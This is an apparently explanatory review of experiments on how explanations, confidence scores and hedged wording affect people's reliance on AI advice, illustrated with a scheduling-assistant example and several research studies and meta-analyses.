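Thirteen of the 16 surveys showed no significant interaction, on any rating, between following a guideline and how well the product performed. If people forgave a product's mistakes when it was open about them, as designers might hope, following a guideline would improve ratings more for the poorly performing product than for the better one.

The exceptions were Guidelines 11, 13 (learn from user behaviour) and 15 (encourage feedback). For Guideline 11, having an explanation available affected trust and expectations of harm more when the product performed worse, but both interactions were below the team's threshold for a small effect. Of the 208 tests across the 16 surveys and 13 ratings, six were significant at the 5% level. The p-values in the published table match tests without a correction for multiple comparisons, so chance alone would produce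 about ten significant results. The exceptions are therefore weak evidence that an explanation compensates for errors.

The surveys are also weak evidence against it. The descriptions of the two levels of performance differed by only a few words, and Li and colleagues suggest that reading them was a poor substitute for experiencing the frustration of using a faulty product. Reading that Maria's assistant "sometimes" errs, for example, is very different from having to explain a missed meeting to a client.

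Even if the interaction is real, it may not benefit users. Offering an explanation would then raise trust most when a product works badly, which is when people have the most reason to doubt it. That would help users only if they opened the explanation and used it to catch errors, which no one could do with a fictional spreadsheet.

### What written descriptions can measure

Social scientists developed this kind of survey to study situations that would be unethical or impractical to create. It suits early design work because a team can compare several versions of a message before building any. Random assignment also lets researchers conclude that a change in the description caused a change in the answers. Li and colleagues cite earlier studies in which such surveys predicted behaviour, including one on who drops out of alcohol treatment, but they say researchers still need to show that the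 surveys predict how people behave with computer systems.

Their participants were American crowd workers, 82% of whom supported the development of AI, and they viewed it more favourably than the American public did. Each survey tested one product and one way of applying a guideline, so the results can't be used to rank the guidelines. The averages may also hide differences between people. Li and colleagues suggest that people with different ways of thinking may respond differently to the same design.

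*In AI We Trust?* (2019) took a similar approach to decision-making systems, using a crowdsourced survey that varied seven factors and measured four aspects of trust. People gave higher trust ratings when a described process used an interpretable model and when the description included how its makers had trained and tested it. These ratings can't show whether participants could have understood the model or used the test results to spot a bad decision.

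### Preparing people for a faulty scheduling assistant

Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, gave people a working assistant much like Maria's. It highlighted sentences in emails that seemed to request a meeting, and clicking a highlight offered a shortcut to the calendar. In early tests people expected such an assistant to be right about 75% of the time, so the researchers set its accuracy at 50% to make sure it would disappoint them. They then tested three ways of preparing people for its mistakes:

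- An accuracy indicator, which showed a half-filled gauge and stated that the assistant was right about 50% of the time.
- Four example sentences, with the assistant's decision and confidence for each. One example was a mistake, in which it judged "Can we discuss in the morning?" unlikely to be a meeting request.
- A slider for adjusting sensitivity, with fewer detections at one end and more at the other.

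In the first study, 150 people tried a short demonstration, saw one, two or all three of these designs, and answered questions. All three designs had the intended effect. People who saw the indicator expected about 68% accuracy, compared with 79% for those who didn't. The examples raised people's sense of understanding from 5.4 to 5.9 on a seven-point scale, and the slider raised their sense of control from 4.7 to 5.6.

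The accuracy figure only partly worked, because people who had just read "50%" still expected about 68% accuracy. The researchers also measured understanding by asking people whether they felt they understood the assistant, and did not test whether they could predict its decisions.

### Two kinds of error at the same accuracy

In the second study, 400 new recruits handled 20 emails with the assistant's help. The researchers built two versions, each with ten correct decisions and ten errors:

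| | Requests highlighted | Other emails left alone | False alarms | Missed requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-alarm version | 5 | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| Missed-request version | 5 | 5 | 2 | 8 |

Kocielnik and colleagues found that people preferred the false-alarm version to the missed-request version. The researchers had expected the opposite, because designers often prefer to avoid false alarms, which users see, while a missed opportunity may go unnoticed. People estimated the accuracy of the false-alarm version at 71% and that of the missed-request version at 58%. They also gave the false-alarm version a higher acceptance score, 5.65 versus 5.12 on a seven-point scale. This score averaged five questions about matters such as usefulness and willingness to use it.

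The researchers' explanation is that people can ignore a wrong highlight, but when the assistant misses a request, they have to read the email carefully and enter the meeting by hand. This fits Horvitz's theory. If ignoring a wrong highlight takes two seconds and a correct one saves 18, the assistant should highlight a sentence when the probability that it contains a request is above 2/(2 + 18), or 0.10. A false alarm would be more serious if the assistant sent an invitation without asking.

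The published counts also imply that the two groups handled different mixes of emails. Of the 20 emails, seven contained a meeting request in the false-alarm version and 13 in the missed-request version. People with the missed-request version therefore had nearly twice as many meetings to arrange, and the assistant had missed eight of them, compared with two in the false-alarm version. This extra work may account for some of the difference in acceptance.

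### More acceptance without better performance

The three designs increased acceptance only in the missed-request version. After using that version, people who had seen one design rated their acceptance at 5.23 on average, compared with 4.56 for people who had seen none. In the false-alarm version, which came close to what people had expected, the designs made no significant difference. Kocielnik and colleagues excluded the groups that saw combinations of designs from the analysis because those groups already differed in acceptance at the start.

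The benefit was mostly less disappointment. With no preparation, acceptance of the missed-request version fell by 0.81 points between the start and end of the study. It fell by 0.17 with the slider and by 0.29 with the indicator, although the evidence for the indicator was weak. The examples alone made no significant difference. The groups were small, with 18 people for the slider and 16 for the indicator.

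The slider's success is hard to attribute to control over the assistant. The researchers assigned each participant a version of the assistant, so moving the slider apparently didn't change the errors it made afterwards. Participants may have become more tolerant of errors because they felt responsible for the setting, or because they learned from the slider that fewer false alarms mean more missed requests.

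People who had seen a design that prepared them for the task handled the emails about as accurately and quickly as those who hadn't. A company could still regard the higher acceptance as a success, since more people might keep using its product. Correct expectations can help users avoid disappointment, but they didn't help them schedule more meetings correctly.

### Stated accuracy and observed accuracy

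A product's stated accuracy usually comes from a test on held-out data, examples its developers kept out of training. The figure may be wrong for a particular user, as when Maria gets a smaller share of scheduling emails than the test set contained. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) studied how people weigh such a figure against their own experience.

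For each of 40 real speed dates, their participants read about the two people, including how one had rated the other, and predicted whether the person who gave the rating would want a second date. Participants then saw a model's prediction and could change their answer, so the experiment recorded behaviour as well as opinions.

In the first experiment, 1,994 people saw the same 40 dates and the same model predictions. Some received no information about the model's accuracy, and the others read that it had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on earlier data. These figures were true, because the researchers had built four models with those accuracies on 500 held-out cases, and all four models made identical predictions for the 40 dates. Halfway through, participants saw their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was always 80%.

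The stated figure affected both how often people switched to the model's answer and how much they said they trusted it. The effect was smaller, but still present, after people learned about the 80%. Paying some participants ten cents for every correct answer made no significant difference. Yin and colleagues caution that much higher stakes, such as a doctor's life-or-death decision, might change the results.

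In further experiments, the researchers varied the model's score on the halfway screen. When the model had been right every time, its stated accuracy still affected trust. When it had been right only 55% of the time, stated accuracy had at most a very small effect. Observed accuracy affected trust regardless of stated accuracy. An exploratory analysis suggested that people compared the model's score with their own and trusted the model more if it did better, except when it fell well short of its stated accuracy.

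These results suggest that experience can correct an inflated claim, but the participants had the unusual help of an exact score after 20 decisions. Maria would have to count the assistant's mistakes herself, and she might never notice some of them. Until she had enough experience, the figure in the product description would influence her more.

People who switch to the model's predictions more often aren't necessarily relying on the model appropriately. A well-calibrated confidence score for each prediction could show them which predictions to reject, which an overall accuracy figure can't do.

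Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, tested all three kinds of information together: a stated accuracy of 60% or 90%, an observed accuracy of 55% or 95%, and the model's confidence in its predictions. Stated and observed accuracy generally had more influence than confidence on whether people followed the model and how much they said they trusted it. This is a problem for Maria, because only the confidence score could show her that "Thursday noon" is a safer proposal than "next Friday".

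## Controlled experiments on explanations in decision-making

A confidence score indicates how far Maria should trust a proposal, but it doesn't include reasons she could check. She could in principle use an explanation to work out which proposals are wrong. Researchers have tested this by giving people decisions with known right answers and comparing their choices when the AI's advice came with an explanation and when it didn't.

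### Two decisions with advice in between

In the standard design, as described earlier, a participant decides, sees the AI's advice and decides again. To test explanations, researchers show them to a randomly chosen group of participants and compare that group's final decisions with those of the participants who saw no explanations.

For numerical estimates, researchers often use the two answers to calculate the weight of advice:

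weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

If someone values an apartment at $1.0 million, sees a model's estimate of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million, their weight of advice is 0.5. It would be 0 if they ignored the model and 1 if they adopted its estimate. Like the switch fraction, weight of advice doesn't show whether people were right to change their answers, so researchers also need to measure overreliance and final accuracy.

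Some researchers show participants the AI's advice immediately, as most products do. This is more realistic, but the researchers can't tell how often participants would have reached the same answer without the advice.

### An example of complementary performance

Experiments also need to compare the accuracy of people using an AI with that of the AI alone. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, reviewed eight earlier experiments on explained advice and found that the AI alone outperformed the assisted people in every one. In an experiment by Lai and Tan, people identified fake hotel reviews with 51% accuracy alone and 75% with the AI's help, but the AI alone reached 87%. Any feature that made people agree with this AI more often would have looked helpful. Bansal and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should aim for complementary performance, in which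 the person and the AI together do better than either does alone.

Suppose Maria and the assistant each read the same 100 messages and get 80 right. How well they can do together depends on whether they get the same ones wrong.

| | Mostly different errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 65 | 78 |
| Only Maria right | 15 | 2 |
| Only the assistant right | 15 | 2 |
| Both wrong | 5 | 18 |
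| Best possible result together | 95 | 82 |

Maria and the assistant get the best possible result only if she chooses the right answer every time they disagree. If she chooses correctly in two out of three disagreements, they get 85 messages right when their errors differ and about 81 when they make mostly the same errors. If an explanation persuades her to side with the assistant every time, the total falls to 80, the assistant's own score.

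### Confidence scores compared with explanations

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) tested confidence information and explanations on the same task. Participants read eight facts about a person from the 1994 US census, such as age, occupation and marital status, and guessed whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice cases, they completed 40 more in which they first gave their own answer and then chose between it and the model's. They earned five cents for each correct final answer and lost two cents for each wrong one.

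The first experiment had 72 participants, nine in each of eight conditions. Participants who saw the model's confidence relied on the model more when its confidence was above 80%, while those who didn't see it relied on the model about equally at every confidence level. Showing the confidence had the same effect on participants who had to hand a case to the model without seeing its answer.

This better-calibrated trust did not make the final answers more accurate. The model was right in 75% of cases, and participants working alone were right in 65%. Cases that were hard for the model were also hard for them, so when a low score made them doubt the model's answer, they had no better answer of their own. Maria would have the same difficulty if she and the assistant made mostly the same errors.

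In the second experiment, nine new participants saw a bar chart of how much each fact had raised or lowered the prediction. The researchers had calculated the bars with the Shapley method, another form of feature attribution. They thought people might take a chart with no long bars as a sign that the prediction was uncertain. However, the participants followed the model about equally often at every confidence level, as did people who saw no extra information. A group of nine is too small to rule out a moderate benefit.

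### More acceptance of right and wrong advice

Bansal and colleagues ran a much larger test, in which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people on Mechanical Turk and, after screening, had about 100 in each condition. Participants classified 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative, or answered 20 questions from an American law school admission test. They saw the AI's answer and confidence immediately, and learned after each case whether they had been right. In the review tasks, the AI was right 84% of the time and participants earned an extra bonus only if their accuracy was above 90%, so they could not earn it by copying the AI.

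On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone and 89% of the time when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, which is complementary performance. When they also saw highlights, generated with LIME, on the words that best supported the AI's answer, they were right 88% of the time. The other two tasks also showed complementary performance, and adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three.

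The averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Maria's panel with reasons had the same problem.

One of the researchers chose convincing phrases by hand to serve as explanations, but these did not significantly improve accuracy on the reviews either. The team also tested adaptive explanations, which highlighted evidence for both answers when the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often when it was unsure, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. To benefit from doubting the AI, they also had to find the right answer themselves.

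For the book reviews, however, explaining the AI's answer improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. People working alone could easily judge most of the reviews that the AI got wrong, and the researchers suggest that participants learned to rely on the AI less after seeing such obvious mistakes.

People's opinions of the AI's help were a poor guide to its effect. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw the hand-picked adaptive explanations called the help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence. But in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), explanations did not make people feel more confident in their decisions than AI advice alone, which raised their confidence slightly.

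### Readable models and missed errors

A readable model avoids the problem of an unfaithful explanation, because people see the calculation itself. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether this helps in four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some saw its formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only the price it predicted. The researchers also compared this two-factor model with an eight-factor one. They chose typical apartments for which both models predicted the same price, so only the presentation differed.

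In the first experiment, people who saw the two-factor formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-factor model. Following the predictions more closely would have helped on typical apartments, where the model was more accurate than the participants.

The researchers then showed everyone an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added more than $1 million for the bathrooms, so its price was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with prices cut to a tenth, gave the same result. Testing whether people can predict a model's output, as researchers often do to evaluate explanations, is therefore a doubtful substitute for testing whether they can catch its errors.

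In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they knew there was a model. Seeing the model's formula then did not significantly affect how well they corrected the model's errors. In the fourth, some participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, seeing the formula again made people worse at correcting the model's price, but the difference essentially disappeared when they saw the warning.

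Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. They recommend flagging unusual cases and hiding a model's workings until a user asks for them. Their participants were laypeople using one kind of model, so specialists might respond differently. Transparency did help the researchers look for the model's weaknesses. They designed the strange apartment after reading the formula and noticing how much weight it gave bathrooms.

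### Explanations without content

An explanation may also affect people even when it tells them nothing. In an experiment by Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked people at a library photocopier to let her go first. When the request was small, 60% agreed if she gave no reason and 94% agreed if she said she was in a hurry. When she said only that she had to make copies, which is an empty reason, 93% agreed.

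*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested how empty explanations affect trust in a nutrition app. Thirty people, in three groups of ten, chose meals for a fictional mother who wanted to lose weight but disliked salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. One group received no explanations, and another learned how the app used the mother's details to calculate calories and nutritional values. The third received empty explanations, for example that the app needed her details "because they are necessary for the algorithm".

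Both kinds of explanation led to similar trust ratings, which were mostly higher than in the group that got no explanation. Four people in each group that got an explanation chose the salad, while no one in the group without one did. The groups were too small for statistical tests, and all the participants had a background in IT. The empty text also claimed that the recommendation would give the best result because the algorithm had calculated it. The calculation was no reason to believe this, but the claim may have influenced the four people in that group who chose the salad, since they said they wanted the best result for the mother.

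Eiband and colleagues recommend comparing real explanations with empty ones to separate the effect of the content from the effect of receiving any explanation. Poor content can also reduce trust. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. An empty explanation may not cause this reaction because it gives people nothing specific to disagree with.

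### Forcing people to think about the advice

Researchers disagree about why explanations so often fail to reduce overreliance. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argue that people rarely analyse each explanation because doing so takes effort. Instead, people form a general impression of the AI's competence and use it to decide whether to follow the AI. Seeing an explanation can then raise their trust even if its content should have worried them.

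The team tested three designs intended to interrupt this habit, which they call cognitive forcing functions:

- On demand: people had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion and explanation.
- Update: people decided first, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- Wait: people saw the suggestion only after 30 seconds.

The experiment's 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replaced it with a similar-tasting one with fewer. Some used one of the three forcing designs, some saw an explanation immediately, with or without a statement of the AI's confidence, and some worked without AI.

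The forcing designs reduced overreliance compared with showing explanations immediately, but they did not eliminate it. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy demanding mental work, so a product that used these designs could help some users much more than others.

The update design has the same sequence as the standard experiment. Researchers who ask participants to decide before seeing the advice may therefore be reducing the overreliance they want to measure, and people may rely more on a product that shows its advice immediately. The third apartment experiment is consistent with this.

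### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, point out that forcing designs also made people reject more correct advice. They argue that overreliance is a choice people make by weighing the effort of checking against the possible gain. In many earlier experiments, reading the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task, so people had little reason to check.

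An invented example shows how the calculation works. Suppose that the assistant's advice is wrong 20% of the time, a check catches 90% of the errors, and each error Maria corrects saves her 10 cents. A check is then worth

0.20 × 0.90 × 10 cents = 1.8 cents

If the time and effort of a check are worth 2 cents to Maria, she should skip it. If a better explanation reduces this to 1 cent, she should check. Other changes have similar effects:

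| Situation | Advice that is wrong | Errors a check catches | Saved per error | Value of a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 20% | 90% | 10 cents | 1.8 cents |
| More accurate assistant | 5% | 90% | 10 cents | 0.45 cents |
| Explanation that reveals few errors | 20% | 30% | 10 cents | 0.6 cents |
| Higher stakes | 20% | 90% | 50 cents | 9 cents |

With the more accurate assistant, even a 1-cent check isn't worthwhile. Maria would accept every error it made, which is complete overreliance by the usual measure, but she would be using her time sensibly. A persuasive explanation can also stop her from checking when she should. If it convinces her that only 10% of the advice is wrong, a check will seem to be worth 0.9 cents, so she will skip one that costs 1 cent.

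Confidence scores can help her decide which proposals to check. If half the proposals have a 5% chance of being wrong and the other half have a 35% chance, a check is worth 0.45 cents for each proposal in the first half and 3.15 cents for each in the second. If a check costs 2 cents, she should therefore check only the second half.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account with mazes. Participants chose which of four exits a maze led to, and an AI that was right 80% of the time suggested one. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted. When the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the error.

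In the first study, 340 people solved either small and medium mazes or large ones. The highlighted route did not affect overreliance in the small and medium mazes but reduced it in the large ones, which took the most effort to solve unaided. The researchers had expected a reduction in the medium mazes too. In later studies, overreliance fell further when the explanation was easier to check, and it also fell when a correct answer earned more money. People also valued explanations more when they were easier to understand or came with harder mazes.

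These results show that an explanation can reduce overreliance without forcing anyone to read it. But in these experiments, every wrong answer came, by design, with a route that contained a visible error. Real explanations often don't expose errors this way. LIME can highlight sensible words for a wrong prediction, and a language model can write a fluent justification for a wrong answer.

### Explanations that let people verify an answer

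*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps with a decision only if it lets the person verify the AI's answer. A route drawn through a maze lets them check the solution, but a bar chart of how age and occupation affected an income prediction doesn't let them check the prediction, because it doesn't show the actual income. Fok and Weld think that for most tasks, no kind of explanation makes verification easy, which would limit what better explanation methods can achieve.

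In the example of the 1.8-cent check, their argument concerns the share of errors that a check can catch, while Vasconcelos and colleagues focus on how much effort the check takes. Buçinca and colleagues doubt that people consider each case carefully enough to choose whether to check. All three accounts could be partly right. Maria may ignore most explanations out of habit, examine one when a wrong invitation would embarrass her, and still miss the error because the word scores don't reveal it. If the panel quoted Daniel's sentence about Thursday, she could verify the date at a glance.

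Fok and Weld also distinguish two ways to judge reliance. Outcome-graded reliance is judged by whether the advice turned out to be right, and strategy-graded reliance by whether following it was sensible given what the person could know. If Maria accepts a proposal with a well-calibrated confidence of 0.95 and it proves wrong, she has overrelied by the first standard but not by the second.

Explanations might also help gradually, by teaching people where a system tends to fail. Maria could learn from several explanations that the assistant misinterprets the word "next", even if none of them let her verify the proposal it came with. Short experiments are unlikely to detect such learning, and the income task took about half an hour and the review task about 13 minutes.

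### Pooled results

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. To compare results across tasks, the researchers used Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

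People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). If the standard deviation of accuracy were 10 percentage points, the second effect would be a loss of about 2.3 points. Neither giving explanations nor showing the AI's confidence made a significant difference, and the researchers suggest that the field pay less attention to both.

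That advice may go too far for explanations. The average combines very different kinds of explanation, so it could hide the benefit of a helpful one, such as a highlighted maze route, if many others don't help people check the AI's answer. The results also varied widely, and the researchers attribute about 98% of the variation to real differences between experiments rather than chance.

A newer analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), the preprint *AutoAnalysis*, dated 26 October, covers only generative AI. The researchers had AI agents find the studies, read them and extract the figures, giving 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, the combination again did worse than the better of the two (g = −0.35). The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage themselves, so errors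 in the automated work could have affected these estimates.

This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. The researchers call the finding exploratory because they did not correct for multiple comparisons and because experiments with explanations may differ from those without them in other ways. The gain doesn't show that people became better at spotting errors, since they could also have improved by agreeing more often with an accurate AI.

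### Why the results vary

Much of the variation in the 2024 analysis depended on who was better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), and when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same interface for several tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
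| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

These experiments suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. People who struggle to spot fake reviews can't easily tell which of the AI's answers to overrule, and to help them, an explanation would have to supply knowledge they lack.

The kind of task mattered too. Human-AI combinations lost performance when people chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27). When people created something, such as a text or an image, the estimate was positive (g = 0.19) but could have been due to chance. This difference may arise because people doing creative work can supply the ideas and leave routine parts to the AI, whereas in most decision experiments the person and the AI each make the whole decision. The 2026 analysis also linked dividing the work to better results.

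The evidence on expertise is less consistent. The type of participant made no significant difference in 2024, but in 2026 crowd workers tended to benefit less from AI than other participants. Zhang and colleagues expect calibrated trust to be more useful to specialists who have knowledge that the model lacks. In their first experiment, they told half of the participants that the model lacked one fact the participants could see, a person's marital status. Telling them this made no significant difference to how much they relied on the model.

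The effect of high stakes is harder to judge from these experiments, because participants had little to lose. The apartment studies paid a flat fee, for example, and the income task paid five cents for a correct answer. Higher rewards reduced overreliance in the maze studies, but a reward of ten cents made no significant difference in the speed-dating experiment by Yin and colleagues. One reason may be that checking was possible only in the mazes, where participants could find the error by putting in more effort, while more effort wouldn't help them find out whether a stranger wanted a second date.

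## Experiments with language models and agents

Most explanations in these experiments were separate from the advice they explained, such as a bar chart, highlighted words or a route through a maze. A language model writes its answer, its reasons and any admission of doubt as one continuous text. If Maria's assistant is a language model, it might write, "Daniel is suggesting lunch on Thursday at noon. You have nothing else on that day, so I'd accept." The message could be just as fluent if the assistant had the wrong Thursday.

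Maria may take the tone and length of this text as signs of the model's confidence, but neither necessarily matches the probability the model assigns to its answer. The reasons given may also be plausible without being faithful to how the model produced the answer. But the text can include features that help her check it, such as a link to a source or a plan she can edit before the model acts. Researchers have tested several of these features separately.

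### Doubt expressed in words

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested how a language model's expressions of doubt affect people who use it to look up medical facts. Their 404 participants, American crowd workers, answered eight yes-or-no questions and could also use any other resource. The researchers took the model's answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing and chose the questions so that four answers were right and four wrong.

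One group saw the answers without any hedge. For two other groups, the researchers replaced the opening "Yes" or "No" of half the answers with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). A fourth group worked without the system. These are the averages that the researchers estimated from their statistical model:

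| | No hedges | First-person hedges | General hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the system | 81% | 75% | 78% | 58% |
| Gave the right answer | 64% | 73% | 68% | 74% |
| Searched the internet themselves | 19% | 27% | 23% | 93% |
| Minutes per question | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.6 |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the system and raised accuracy. General hedges had weaker effects in the same direction, but these could have been due to chance. An exploratory analysis attributed the gain in accuracy to less overreliance on wrong answers, although some overreliance remained.

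The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so the hedges did not indicate which answers were wrong. People in the first-person group were right about 76% of the time on hedged answers and 74% on the others, so they seem to have become more careful in general. More care was bound to help with a system that was wrong half the time, especially as people who searched for themselves did better than people who used the system. If a system is right nine times in ten, randomly placed hedges will mostly lead people to doubt correct answers.

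Hedging some answers may also make the others look more certain. Participants who saw general hedges agreed with 71% of the hedged answers and 85% of the unhedged ones. One participant who saw first-person hedges wrote, "If the AI seemed confident I assumed he was correct most of the time." For Maria, then, a "maybe" on some proposals is useful only if the proposals without one are safer.

A company may hesitate to use the more effective wording, because first-person hedges lowered people's average willingness to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale. None of the wordings changed how transparent people thought the system was. All three groups rated their understanding of its answers, including when those answers might be wrong, at about four out of five. The group without hedges gave this rating after agreeing with 81% of answers from a system that was right half the time.

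Small differences in wording can matter a great deal. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on an answer after different opening phrases:

| Opening phrase | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

These percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests as few as 25 judgements per phrase, so the order of phrases with similar percentages may not be reliable. But the range is wide. People relied on a plain "I would answer" as often as on "I'm fairly sure", so readers apparently treat an unhedged answer as a fairly confident one.

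### Model confidence and what readers infer

A language model gives each possible answer a probability, which most products don't display. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of this information readers get from the model's text. Each of the 301 participants read 40 questions, each with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from academic and professional subjects, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

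The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own probabilities in two ways. The first, expected calibration error, sorts answers into groups by confidence and measures how far the average confidence in each group is from the share of right answers:

ECE = Σ (n/N) · |confidence − accuracy|

Here n is the number of answers in a group and N is the total. Suppose Maria rates 80 answers at 0.9, of which 60% are right, and 20 at 0.5, of which half are right. Her error is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0, or 0.24. The error was much larger for the participants than for the models. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because participants overestimated the models' accuracy.

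The second measure is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.75 and 0.78, and readers of their explanations scored about 0.59 or 0.60. The models' probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but readers got very little of it from the explanations.

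Steyvers and colleagues chose questions on which the models' confidence ranged fairly evenly from low to high, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. People used to better answers would look overconfident on such a set. The choice of questions doesn't explain why participants were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write explanations in nine styles, combining three levels of stated confidence with three lengths. With GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The shortest style gave only the answer and a stated level of confidence. People's confidence closely followed the confidence expressed in the wording. It also increased with length, even though longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Gönül and his co-authors had found a similar effect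 of length and tone in a study of forecasts almost two decades earlier.

Some of the doubt in these explanations was there only because the prompt asked for it. One question concerned two carts that collide and stick together, and GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they then have the same velocity. When told to sound unsure, it wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions, but still concluded that their velocities would be the same. A reader who noticed the contradiction would have a reason to doubt a correct answer. Telling a model to sound unsure is therefore a poor substitute for matching its wording to its actual confidence.

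To estimate the effect of linking wording to the model's confidence, the researchers reanalysed only the judgements from the second experiment where the two happened to match. In this subset, people's confidence was better calibrated and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is a simulation, since no one used a system that adjusted its wording, and people might learn to read such a system differently over time.

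Participants in the multiple-choice task also gave their own answers, and the matched wording did not make those answers more accurate. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right in 33% of cases and the model was right in 39%. Zhang and colleagues also found no improvement in accuracy when they showed people numerical confidence in the income task.

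### Written explanations and the "persuasion paradox"

Early in 2026, Cohen, Feng and colleagues argued in *The Persuasion Paradox* that fluent written explanations increase people's confidence and reliance without reliably making them more accurate, and that in visual puzzles these explanations make people much less able to recover from the AI's mistakes. The researchers later revised and retitled the paper, and the difference between the two versions shows how easily the results of a small experiment can be overinterpreted.

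The puzzles were grids of shapes with one panel missing. In the first experiment, 27 people solved each puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw either a written explanation or a heatmap of the parts of the image that mattered. They could change their answer after each step. Average accuracy rose from 37% to 50% after they saw the AI's answer and was 49% after the explanation. Confidence hardly changed after the AI's answer, but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale after the explanation.

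This increase is weak evidence about the effect of fluent text. The averages combine written explanations with heatmaps. The explanation also always came last, so people may have grown more confident simply because they were seeing the puzzle for the third time. Finally, an image network chose the answer and Claude 3.7 wrote the reasons for it, so the text could not have been the network's own account of its decision.

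In two further experiments, each participant saw one kind of support, with 20 people in each group. They solved ten puzzles or ten logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was right on six of the ten. The first version of the paper gives these accuracy figures:

| | Visual puzzles | Logic questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 24.6% | Not tested |
| AI's answer | 53.5% | 48.5% |
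| Answer and written AI explanation | 57.0% | 72.5% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | Not tested | 55.5% |
| Answer and probability of each option | 60.5% | 47.0% |
| AI alone | 60.0% | 60.0% |

The claim about mistakes is based on error recovery, which is how often people rejected a wrong answer and found the right one. In the puzzles, people with written explanations recovered from 16% of the AI's errors (13 of 80), and people who saw its probabilities recovered from 38% (30 of 80). Each percentage comes from 20 people who faced four errors each.

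The first version reported a significant difference in error recovery between conditions (p < .001), but the test statistic, 50.55, was the same as the one for accuracy. Two different measures would be very unlikely to give the same value, so the accuracy result may have been entered twice. The test also compared six groups, although there were only five groups of participants. The sixth was a decision rule that the researchers applied to the data afterwards.

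In the revised version, Cohen and colleagues report that the difference in error recovery was not significant (p = .055). The gap between 13 and 30 recoveries could still reflect a real effect, so this result doesn't show that the explanations were harmless. But the experiment, with groups of 20 students and no advance calculation of how many were needed, was too small to distinguish a large effect from a small one. The evidence justifies a larger experiment, but not a general warning about fluent text.

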